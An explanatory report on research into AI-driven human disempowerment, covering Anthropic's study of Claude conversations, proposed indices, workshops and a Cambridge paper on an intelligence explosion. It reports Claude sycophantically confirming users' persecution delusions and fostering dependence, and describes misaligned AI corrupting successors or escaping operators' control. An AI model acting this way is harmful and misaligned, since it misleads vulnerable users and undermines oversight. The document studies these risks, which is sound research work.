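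Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. The team's example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this standard, Oberman's driver isn't disempowered, because she still gets where she wants to go, even though she can't find her way without an assistant. Krook would worry about her more than the team would. Deferring to someone else doesn't automatically count as disempowerment either, since people often have good reasons to do it.

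The team could seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether this harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses it. The team call disempowerment "actualised" when the conversation contains signs that it happened, such as the user regretting a message they had sent.

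### How the team rated the conversations

The analysis had four steps:

1. The team took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025.
2. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or about 7%.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential.
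4. Opus described the behaviour behind the ratings, and software grouped similar descriptions so that a model could summarise each group.

The steps follow Clio, a method for studying conversations without anyone reading them. The researchers saw totals and group summaries. The phrases quoted in those summaries are illustrations, not users' exact words.

The rates in the table are shares of the whole sample, including the conversations that Haiku removed. They come from Anthropic's own account of the study, and the rates for mild and moderate cases are approximate.

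| Potential for | What makes a case severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

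The 0.076% rate for severe reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. At that rate, a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily, assuming that it and its users behave like Claude and its users. The number of people affected could be smaller, because one person can have several of these conversations. If each affected person had four a day, the total would be 19,000 people.

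Signs of actualised disempowerment were rarer. Opus found them for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and for action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). It found none for value judgements. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

The risk depends heavily on the subject. According to the paper, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of at least one kind, although Anthropic's description of the same chart gives about 9.5%. The paper's rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. It was close to zero for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

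### What happens in these conversations

In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users' theories became more elaborate. Such flattering agreement was the most common cause of reality distortion potential, while fabrication was rare. Conversations with this potential were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

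In another group, users asked Claude for the exact words to send to someone they were attracted to. Claude wrote whole messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Users appeared to send these with few or no changes and then came back for the next one. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

A third group of users asked Claude to judge their partners. Claude called the partners manipulative or narcissistic after hearing only one side, and sometimes told users to leave. These conversations are hard to rate because some of the partners may really have been abusive, and neither Claude nor the model that rated the conversations could check. If they were, Claude's description was accurate and may have helped someone escape.

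Users mostly asked for these answers and seldom objected to them. In conversations with reality distortion potential, the problem usually got worse over the exchange. With value judgements and actions, users more often returned for the same kind of help at about the same level.

Sharma's team also had Opus rate four "amplifying factors", which don't disempower anyone by themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the AI appeared in 1 in 1,200, dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and treating it as a superior authority in 1 in 3,900. The more severe each factor was, the more often Opus also found potential for disempowerment and signs that it had actually occurred. But Opus rated the factors and the disempowerment from the same transcript, so a general impression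 that a conversation was unhealthy could have raised both ratings.

A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, the post announcing the study, pointed out that the three kinds of disempowerment potential may also occur in the same conversation. If they never occurred together, about 1 in 700 conversations would have at least one severe rating. If the two rarer kinds occurred only alongside reality distortion, the figure would be 1 in 1,300.

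### Why users may approve

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

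The fall in approval is partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs used to identify actualised action distortion. The paper also reports low approval for actualised value judgement distortion, but this result deserves little weight because the team had found no confirmed example to check their classifier against.

Oberman's advice model assumes that people who rely on an AI more also approve of it more. The ratings are consistent with this but don't test it, because they show whether people liked a conversation, not how their approval changed as their reliance grew.

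Approval matters because developers often train a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Sharma's team tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged them much. The result is rough because the AI that graded the replies sometimes judged identical advice differently depending on whether Claude had added something like "but you know best".

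### How reliable are the rates?

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level for 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level for 96%. This is reasonable agreement on a subjective question, but it is weak evidence of how well Opus detects events as rare as 1 in 1,300.

Another reader of the announcement suspected that false alarms alone could exceed such a low rate. This is possible given the study's numbers. Opus rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it read, or roughly 1%, as severe cases of reality distortion. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1% of the harmless conversations it read, errors would account for nearly all of the severe ratings. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that small. In a separate test, Haiku made the opposite error and removed about 12% of the conversations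 with moderate or severe potential.

Opus flagged some conversations by mistake. In the second most common type of conversation it flagged for users treating Claude as an authority, users instead made Claude address them as "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates.

The evidence for a rise over time has different problems. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released around then, but they probably don't explain the whole rise, which took several months.

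Sharma's team note that people may have changed which conversations they rate. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations were potentially disempowering and 400 others were complaints about simple failures, better models might reduce those complaints to 100. The potentially disempowering share would then rise from 5% to about 7%, even if people used the chatbot in the same way. The share also rose within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a change of subject isn't the whole explanation. But a change in what people rate could still explain the rise, because simple failures could have declined within those subjects too.

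Apart from the rated conversations, all the data come from one company's consumer product during one week. Outsiders can't draw the same sample, but the team published its rating instructions, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot.

### From one person to a society

Sharma and colleagues suggest how situational disempowerment could contribute to gradual disempowerment. They expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AI before they face it from AI working alone. If such teams win because they are faster, but their output doesn't reflect their human members' values, then more of the economy and culture will stop reflecting those values too. The researchers didn't observe any such teams, so this remains a hypothesis.

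They also accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A translator who loses her job to AI may have no influence on the industry, but she isn't situationally disempowered if she understands what has happened, knows what she values and acts accordingly. A man whom a chatbot has convinced that he is a prophet is situationally disempowered, even if he still has a vote and a job that his employer can't automate.

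Adding up individual cases doesn't solve this, because the total effect depends on whether the cases push in the same direction. Suppose chatbots change the votes of 1% of an electorate of 10 million. If half of those 100,000 people switch each way between two parties, the result stays the same. If they all switch from one party to the other, the gap between the parties changes by 200,000 votes. Severity ratings don't record direction. Sharma's team cite earlier experiments in which a language model with a strong opinion shifted the views people expressed when writing with it, so a common direction is possible.

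The study may also miss a loss of collective influence. It rates coding as almost free of risk, which makes sense if the risk is to someone's beliefs and values. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument starts with AI taking over useful work, and coding is the most common use in the sample. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes the opposite problem, that measures of AI adoption can overstate disempowerment. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in an important sense. The post recommends interviewing people about how using AI has affected their work.

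One group of moderate action distortion cases shows the difference between the two levels. Users told Claude to write complete news articles, mostly on military and political topics, that AI detectors wouldn't flag. These users apparently got what they wanted, so it is hard to see them as victims. The articles might instead mislead their readers, who don't appear in the data.

Researchers could learn more about individuals by following the same users for months, interviewing them, and randomly assigning people to different chatbots in trials, all of which Sharma and colleagues recommend. These methods could help explain results like those of a small survey described in *I started with a workplace question*, in which people who used AI every day reported the most deference to it and the most difficulty working without it. Daily use might have caused the difficulty, or people who already found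 the work hard might have turned to AI more often.

Researchers would need a different kind of record to connect findings about individuals to institutions. It would have to show which budgets, laws or court decisions followed an AI's advice, how often officials rejected that advice, and whether rejecting it had any effect.

### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

In Wiblin's interview, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud said his co-author Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, was trying to create a Gradual Disempowerment Index with several other people. The index would directly track how much agency people are losing over time.

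Duvenaud called this a very hard problem, because someone has to define what a group wants and work out what would have happened otherwise. For example, a government might raise pensions when most voters want it to. If it would have raised them anyway, the voters didn't influence the decision, but the pension figures would look the same as if they had.

Turan and his colleagues don't seem to have published their index. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI through society, readiness for AGI in 2030, and threats to American democracy. The team may still be working on theirs or may plan to publish it elsewhere. All three listed indexes combine forecasting questions. A disempowerment index built the same way would show what forecasters expect to happen, and someone would still have to decide which events count as a loss of influence.

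Duvenaud was also working on a way to avoid choosing those events in advance. He and several others, including Alec Radford, who helped create GPT, were training language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1930. They planned to test how well such a model could be prompted to predict newspaper headlines from 1940. They could then use the best prompting methods to ask a model trained on text up to 2025 about 2035. This would let them ask broader questions than what fraction of people will have jobs, which Duvenaud thinks may be the wrong question. But success at predicting the 1940s wouldn't show that the method works for a period in which AI replaces most workers, since no past period was like that.

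Oberman says a measure of lost power should separate control from luck, have a meaningful zero and maximum, avoid assumptions about which goals people are likely to have, and show how much a person has lost. He rejects one well-known measure partly because it gives a high score to someone who receives rewards whatever she does. An index based on living standards would likewise give a high score to citizens who live on generous state payments they can't influence. Another measure counts how many different futures a person's actions can bring about. It avoids this problem but doesn't account for whether the person wants any of those futures.

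Universities have produced related measures. In 2026 Stanford's Digital Economy Lab launched its AI Economic Indicators, which track adoption, jobs, wages and whether AI complements workers or replaces them (MeriTalk SLG, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform*). These provide evidence about whether employers need people less, the economic condition in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but not about whether people lose political influence as a result. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues in a group led from Carnegie Mellon, comes closer to measuring power by proposing a combined measure of how far different parties can shape the development and use of AI. Such a measure could show that a few companies have most of the power over AI, but people run those companies, so this wouldn't show that humanity as a whole was losing control.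 A small independent website, *Tracking AI Influence*, focuses explicitly on gradual disempowerment and collects indicators for the economy, culture and society.

The proposal most closely related to the fears of Kulveit's team comes from RAND, an American research institute that is not part of a university. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend tracking how many members of "decisive coalitions" are human. In voting theory, a decisive coalition is a group that can settle a matter if its members agree. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could return decisions to people if they had to.

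An invented board with seven votes, four of which settle any question, shows what such a measure could detect.

| Votes held by AI systems | Four-member groups made up only of people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

With three AI votes, people still have a majority, but they can overrule the AI systems only if all four people agree. Most of this decline would not show up in a simple count of human seats.

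The table treats every human member as independent. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for chatbots, which may improve their work at first. If one of the four remaining people always votes as her AI adviser suggests, the humans on the board can no longer win a vote against the AI systems, although the official record still shows a human majority. Detecting this would require data on how she reaches her decisions, like the data Sharma's team collected from private users, but gathered from people in office.

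## Research lists and workshops

Raymond Douglas published *Concrete Research Projects* in May 2025. The list draws on discussions with Duvenaud, Krueger and Kulveit and covers six kinds of work. The project he most wished he had time for was measuring human influence. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. He promised comments to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan, and had received seven plans at his last update.

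| Type of project | Example | Method | Progress since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Find the strongest version of the claim that people with loyal AI can keep their share of power | Argument that spells out every assumption the claim needs | Davidson and Kulveit have debated it without reaching agreement |
| Social science | Explain how Britain's aristocracy lost power with little bloodshed | Historical case study | Duvenaud has drawn the comparison in an interview, but only briefly |
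| Indicators and policy | Choose a set of measures of human influence | Statistics and forecasting | Moon and Boudreaux have proposed one measure, and Turan has planned an index |
| Technical and mathematical | See whether groups of AI agents can escape bad but stable situations | Simulations with hundreds of agents | Researchers have let AI agents rewrite the rules of a simulated fishery |
| Differential progress | Build AI that gathers and summarises information on a huge scale | Designing and testing tools | Forethought, a research organisation, published articles on such tools in 2026 |
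| AI complementarity | Reward models for working well with people | Tests with human users | Sturgeon and colleagues have built a benchmark, but with simulated users |

Douglas also said that people often misread *Gradual Disempowerment* as mainly about competition, when harm can have other causes. Some drugs, for example, lead people to harm themselves without giving anyone a competitive advantage. He suggested imagining a single world government strong enough to regulate all competition, then asking which parts of the problem would remain. Officials might still flatter their superiors, buy votes and build coalitions. If he is right, contracts like those that helped Tewolde's AI agents cooperate would solve only part of the problem.

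Another project concerns property rights. Many economic models assume that these rights will hold, so they can't show whether people would lose what they own. Douglas would like researchers to study when property rights have broken down in the past, what keeps them stable now, and what would happen if AI systems held them too. Davidson's argument that human owners would keep economic power depends heavily on the answers.

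Douglas thinks red tape is crucial in the short term but "basically doomed" in the long term. Lawmakers would first need indicators of which barriers are worth having, and people may learn to satisfy an indicator without solving the problem. For instance, an agency could have an official sign every automated decision without reading it. Governments may also not welcome an accurate measure, because they may have their own reasons to reduce their citizens' influence.

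The most ambitious technical project is to develop a theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other. The Prague group has been seeking one in its work on hierarchical agency. Douglas doubts that giving individuals more power would be enough, because healthy democracies also need citizens who want constitutions and law enforcement, and their society partly shapes those wants. He hopes for a formal description of a "friendly Leviathan", a state that is neither too strong nor absent, and suggests that a good theory should explain why the US Constitution doesn't lead to centralised power. His best guess is that people will have to wait for early, aligned AGI to work this out, which would mean relying on AI to design protections against relying on it too much.

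A commenter questioned the work on complementarity, arguing that full automation would probably follow soon anyway. Douglas replied that the period when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone is worth extending because it is especially useful for solving problems. The commenter answered that more useful tools would also attract more investment in AI, which could shorten that period. One attempt to extend it, discussed in Wiblin's interview with Duvenaud, is Workshop Labs, which wants people to create and own digital copies of their expertise. A worker who owned a copy would have something to sell once an AI could do her job, but its price would fall quickly if rival systems had the same skills.

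### Testing forecasts on the past

Forecasts about society after AGI are hard to check while there is still time to act on them. In August 2025, Duvenaud's team was addressing this by training language models only on text from before a chosen year, so that researchers can compare the models' forecasts with what happened next. The team had planned a test on newspaper headlines but not yet run it. Even a small amount of text from after the chosen year could spoil the results. For example, a 1920 novel with a foreword from 1960 might reveal how the Second World War ended.

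Trying several ways of asking a question and keeping the one that forecasts best can also make that method look better than it is. Suppose a researcher scores forecasts on 20 yes-or-no questions. Someone guessing at random has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right. If the researcher tries 20 unrelated ways of asking, none better than guessing, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will score that well. She could guard against this by choosing a method using questions from one period and testing it on questions from another.

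Duvenaud hopes the method could also help people compare policies by forecasting the effects of each. This is harder to test, because researchers can observe only the results of the policy a government chose. A model trained on text up to 1930 could be used to predict American employment after the New Deal, but nobody knows what employment would have been without it.

### Vancouver, San Diego and Berkeley

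Duvenaud, Kulveit, Douglas and Nora Ammann organised their first workshop in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, during the International Conference on Machine Learning. They wanted to know what roles people could play after AI surpasses human abilities, and which good outcomes, if any, would be stable. The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists political theory, economics, history and cooperative AI among the fields involved. The 13 speakers included machine-learning researchers, a political scientist, a legal scholar and staff of several policy organisations.

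In the first keynote, "Can Goodness Compete?", Joe Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy asked whether anyone with other aims could compete with "locusts", imagined agents that use every resource to copy themselves as fast as possible. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) lists several versions of the problem. Making AI safe may make it slower or more expensive, and moral rules may forbid useful actions. Competition can also leave everyone worse off, as when rivals build huge arsenals against one another.

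An invented example shows how a small handicap compounds. Two groups start with equal wealth. One group, the locusts, reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends part of its income on its members and grows by 8%. After a century, the second group is about 2,200 times richer than it was, but its share of the two groups' total wealth has fallen from 50% to 14%. After two centuries, its share is about 2.5%.

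Under the strategy-stealing assumption, the second group could copy the locusts, reinvest everything now and enjoy its wealth later. This would work for someone who only cares about the distant future, but not for parents, whose children need care now. Carlsmith also discussed the usual alternatives of making believable agreements or restricting competition, but Schaeffer noted that it was "not at all clear" how likely such coordination is to succeed.

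Two later speakers disagreed about whether competition would force states to treat their citizens worse. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how institutions affect both people's wellbeing and a state's ability to compete. If a new technology gives an advantage to states that limit welfare, those states may win, even if the technology seems harmless. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, replied with a game-theoretic model of two competing states, in which an equilibrium preserves welfare. This is encouraging if two powers dominate AI, but states might not reach that equilibrium, and the result may not hold for more rivals.

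Other talks concerned culture. Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented empirical work on "culture lock-in", in which AI-written text influences what people write and so entrenches particular beliefs. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AI acting on good values, so that later models would learn from them in the same way that models after Sydney picked up its behaviour from online text.

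Duvenaud wished he had asked the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, he wrote that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there". To him, the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He had hoped the workshop would make more people realise this, but worried that it would instead suggest that experts were calmly handling the situation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, which supported the event, quoted this judgement in its account.

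The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, the first day of NeurIPS. Stephen Casper of MIT joined the organisers (Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*). One subject was the cost of a global basic income. Even $10 a day for 8 billion people would cost about $29 trillion a year, nearly as much as the American economy produces. AI-driven growth might eventually make this affordable, but people would be asking for it after losing much of their bargaining power.

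Participants in San Diego also disagreed about priorities. Some thought aligning AI would be fairly easy and wanted to work on everything else. Others thought it would be very hard and hoped that discussing the future after AGI would persuade people not to build it. Nobody had a good explanation of how the world could go well for people, although the organisers felt participants were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the question.

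The third workshop, in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, had three themes: political economy, the roles AI might take in society, and cultural and moral change. It drew on economics, political science and sociology as well as machine learning. The speakers announced in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* included Krueger, on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI", and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, on "A typical, reasonably-good future", a subject close to what Duvenaud had found missing in Vancouver.

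### The Cambridge paper on an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 the University of Cambridge published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), about a process much faster than gradual disempowerment. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and Davidson, as well as senior researchers at AI companies. They signed in their own names, not on behalf of their employers, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24.

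Their argument starts from AI systems that can do all AI research. Better systems then amount to a larger research workforce, which produces still better systems. But new ideas get harder to find. The balance between these effects depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Central estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. This result is uncertain because two of the three 90% ranges for r include values below 1. The calculation also leaves out possible shortages of computing power and data.

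Chan and colleagues expect people to lose influence first inside AI companies. As staff do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems. Misaligned AI could then corrupt the development of its successors or escape its operators' control, which might lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Sahoo describes a similar loss of skill in public institutions, but over decades.

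The paper's other concern is how power is distributed among people. Courts, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. In the longer run, automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize or consolidate power. Kulveit's team made much the same point about police and soldiers, but they think citizens could lose their influence even if nobody tried to seize power. Chan and colleagues don't cite *Gradual Disempowerment*. They discuss how little time society would have to adapt to job disruption, but don't consider that governments that no longer need citizens' work might treat them worse.

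The difference in speed affects which research is useful. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an explosion begins, because it would outpace normal policymaking. They propose that companies report how much of their research AI does, that independent auditors work inside some of these companies, and that governments consider ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. These measures depend more on legal powers and access to companies than on new theory. A historical case study or a mathematics of hierarchical agency could arrive too late to help, although it would still matter if governments slowed the process.

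Some of the data Chan and colleagues want would also help Douglas's project on indicators. They cite Anthropic's own figures, which show AI doing 1% of the company's research work under light human direction in March 2026 and 26% by August. The figures show how quickly one organisation can hand over work, but not how often its staff still overrule the AI. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report their use of AI in important research decisions, which would come closer to measuring influence.

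Efforts to control an intelligence explosion could themselves reduce people's influence. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Douglas had guessed that moving advanced AI research into a single national laboratory would reduce racing and therefore the risk of misaligned AI, but might make a coup more likely and leave citizens with less power over the state. The first project on his list was to work out how such risks interact when they develop at once.

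## How academic incentives shape the agenda

Since 2024, researchers have finished several experiments on chatbots, but nobody has published the general theory that the Prague group set out to find in 2022 or the index of human influence that Turan planned. The theory and the index may be harder to produce than the experiments, and universities, publishers and funders may also reward some kinds of work more than others.

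The evidence on incentives is indirect, so it can make an influence plausible but can't prove it. It consists of the groups' own accounts of how they organised themselves, the dates and venues of their publications, the acknowledgements in their papers, and their members' job changes. None of it records why a researcher chose one project over another. If a paper fits a conference's rules, for example, its authors may have written it for the conference, or they may have written what they wanted and then looked for somewhere to publish it.

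### Publishing

Kulveit's team put the full version of their disempowerment paper online in January 2025. The short version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), takes up 11 pages in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Vancouver that July.

ICML limited submissions to eight pages and set a deadline of 30 January, the same month the full version was released. Within that limit, the short version had to cover the economy, culture and the state, explain how the three affect one another, and answer opponents. Its abstract still contains every main step of the argument, from the replacement of human work to permanent disempowerment, so it was presumably shortened by cutting examples and reasoning that a sceptical reader would want.

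The rules also required each title to begin with "Position:" and state a view, so a paper named after its subject became "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment". The new title states the authors' conclusion but not the conditions it depends on.

ICML also began requiring a summary for non-specialists that year. The one on the conference's page for *Position* reuses the executive summary of the full version. It ends with a much stronger claim than the loss of influence itself, which is that losing influence everywhere and permanently could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish.

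ICML told reviewers of position papers to judge mainly whether a paper makes a compelling case for a view that deserves more attention from machine-learning researchers. They also considered its reasoning, importance, use of earlier literature and chances of starting a useful discussion. The main track instead emphasizes original research and new results. Reviewers don't have to agree with a position paper, so acceptance means that they found its argument worth discussing, not necessarily that they believed it.

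The review process has some safeguards. It is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers aren't told each other's names, although in this case a reviewer could have found the full version online with all six names on it. Authors must also describe and answer at least one serious opposing view in the main text, which is useful, although they choose which opponents to answer.

ICML ran its first track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS (2025) followed a year later. NeurIPS had received 657 submissions by its May deadline and rejected 140 of them (21%) before review, some because the organisers had trouble understanding the argument. Many researchers evidently want to publish position papers. Before 2024, a machine-learning professor who wrote one would have had to submit it to a track that judged papers mainly on new results.

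The influence of these tracks is easy to overstate. Drexler's report and the paper by Critch and Krueger appeared in 2019 and 2020, before either track existed, and Davidson based his detailed reply on the full version of the disempowerment paper. The tracks probably didn't create the idea, but they let academics get credit for working on it. They may also influence what such papers recommend. In its 2026 criteria, ICML again told reviewers that they needn't agree with a paper, but added a call to action as a criterion. Researchers who believe, as Kulveit's team do, that nobody has a workable plan now have a reason to propose something anyway.

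The Czech state's register of research results lists *Position* as a paper in conference proceedings, the same category it would use for a paper from that conference with new theorems or experiments. A university in Prague that reports its output by category can therefore count a paper that makes an argument the same way as one that reports a discovery. The register classifies the paper's subject as "Other natural sciences", although the paper is about taxes, culture and democracy.

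Philosophy journals work more slowly than conferences. Kasirzadeh posted her paper on accumulative risk on 15 January 2024, then revised it three weeks later and again on 17 January 2025. *Philosophical Studies* published it on 30 March 2025, 440 days after the first version, while Kulveit's paper went from preprint to conference in about six months. Kasirzadeh's last revision came in the same month as the full disempowerment paper, so the journal article could hardly respond to it.

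In return, she could write at greater length. Her article is 29 pages long, although a two-column ICML page holds more text than a journal page. The delay did little harm because anyone could read the preprint. Slow publication is worse for experiments because the models tested may be obsolete before the journal version appears. Experimenters therefore have a reason to prefer conferences, but the Prague group chose a journal for its study of AI bias.

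### Careers and pay

When the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) started in 2022, its founders said they had paired a university group with a nonprofit to combine the nonprofit's flexibility and better pay with the university's easy access to experts. They thought some of their readers in AI safety undervalued these experts' knowledge. They called parts of academic culture "dysfunctional and inadequate" but admired some of its norms, and they expected their critics to help them keep to those norms.

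The group's remaining reason was about careers. They expected that someone who wanted an academic job would lose far fewer "academic CV points" by working with them than by doing independent research or joining an unusual technical think tank. The group could also supervise master's and doctoral dissertations, so a doctoral student who took the required courses could make this work her main project.

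This is a recruiter's opinion, not a survey of applicants, but it shows that the founders thought career drawbacks were keeping people out of the field and designed the group partly to reduce them.

Academic incentives could affect which subject a researcher chooses. Suppose a doctoral student has three years. She can do four nine-month experiments, each with a 70% chance of producing a publishable paper, or spend the whole time on a new theory with a 10% chance of success. If the theory succeeded, it would be worth as much to the field as 50 of the experimental papers.

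| | Four experiments | One theory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing with at least one paper | 99% | 10% |
| Expected value to the field, in experimental papers | 2.8 | 5 |

The theory is better for the field, but a student who works on it has a 90% chance of finishing without a publication, so most students would sensibly choose the experiments. A salaried researcher whose next contract didn't depend on papers could work on the theory, and a nonprofit can offer such a contract if its donors are patient.

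The Prague group's output is consistent with this. Its study of AI bias appeared in a leading journal, while its work on hierarchical agency has mostly appeared as online posts. In his 2024 interview with Filan, Kulveit called hierarchical agency "a bit of a moonshot" and said it would be difficult to work on nothing else. He said the group was splitting its time mostly between a theory of agents with limited reasoning and language-model experiments, which produce results quickly. He also admitted that the group was slightly overstretched, and named four collaborators.

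But Kulveit gave other reasons for the experiments. The group might be able to use them to test a theory if it found one, and they kept its members in touch with current technology. He also pointed out that it took some of the best mathematicians of the last century to invent game theory, which is enough to explain slow progress on a similar theory. If the group cared mainly about its publication record, it would probably have stopped looking for a theory years ago.

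Kulveit wanted ACS to be an institutional home where people do research as their job. He contrasted it with the original form of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, whose fellows typically stayed for a limited period. He thought ACS's projects were usually too big for a fellowship. But the jobs ACS advertised in 2025 ran for only one or two years, and the group has already spent more than four years looking for its theory.

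### Disciplines

ICML's reviewers are mostly machine-learning researchers. They can judge whether AI might soon do most office work, but they have no special knowledge of how oil revenue affects democracy or why states extended the vote, both of which the disempowerment argument depends on.

Criticism from outside machine learning came through other channels, such as blogs. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the blogger called the paper one of the smarter arguments they had seen but was "very far from convinced", and asked when people had ever been in control. The question challenges the first of the paper's six claims, because people can't lose influence they never had. The paper needs only the weaker premise that societies have responded to people's needs to a useful degree, which the growth of schooling and voting rights supports. Still,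 a referee who studied institutions might have required the paper to specify how large that degree was.

The post also mentioned how cheaply people were copying DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Cheap copies would make it harder for a few companies to own all the useful AI, but they would also make it cheaper to replace workers, so they aren't clear evidence against the paper.

Filan, who interviews AI safety researchers, raised Norway and Australia with Kulveit in 2024, months before the paper appeared, as counterexamples to the link between oil and weak democracy. Kulveit answered that he expected the link to hold on average and didn't think single countries showed much. Good criticism can thus reach the group without formal review, but in this case it depended on an interviewer happening to think of the question.

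ACS also limits its own range. Kulveit told Filan that the group keeps to problems where physics, mathematics, machine learning and complex systems research can help, and that it wouldn't venture into subjects such as legal systems. He mentioned PIBBSS as the broader organisation, and agreed that a fellow's work there on suing AI companies for the risks they create was a good example of what ACS would not do. These limits help a small group do its work well, but they also make its members unlikely to produce the detailed studies of courts, parliaments and tax systems that their own argument requires.

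Researchers' training may affect which causes of disaster they consider. Vredenburgh suspected that the philosophers she was answering had left out accumulative risk because of the way many people in AI safety picture the causes of an existential threat. Philosophers have so far taken up Kasirzadeh's distinction more readily than economists or historians.

Some social scientists do contribute. Jedlička, who complained about the thin social science in both main papers, made his own proposal, and political scientists spoke at the workshops. But a talk takes a day, while a historical study of how the British aristocracy lost power could take years. Economists and historians would probably get little credit in their departments for an ICML paper, as would computer scientists for an article in a history journal. Joint work therefore suits people who already have secure jobs or a funder willing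 to pay for their time.

### Access to models and data

Kulveit told Filan that research on negotiation between models required basically nothing more than access to an application programming interface (API), which lets anyone with a credit card send questions to a commercial language model from their own programs. He said that many such questions could be studied without the model's internal numbers. His group had written a tool called InterLab to make the experiments easier to run. In one test case, a buyer's AI negotiates for a car with a seller's AI, and it shouldn't obey a message from the seller's AI saying that the deal is too good to refuse. Filan thought that outsiders had an advantage in this kind of work because it doesn't require training a large model.

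Testing a language model can cost far less than testing people. The AI bias study used 109 pairs of product descriptions, so having one model choose from each pair in both orders takes 218 choices. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. If each choice used 1,000 tokens at an assumed price of $10 per million, the whole set would cost $2.18. A hundred human judges who spent one minute on each pair would need about 182 hours, which would cost roughly $2,700 at $15 an hour.

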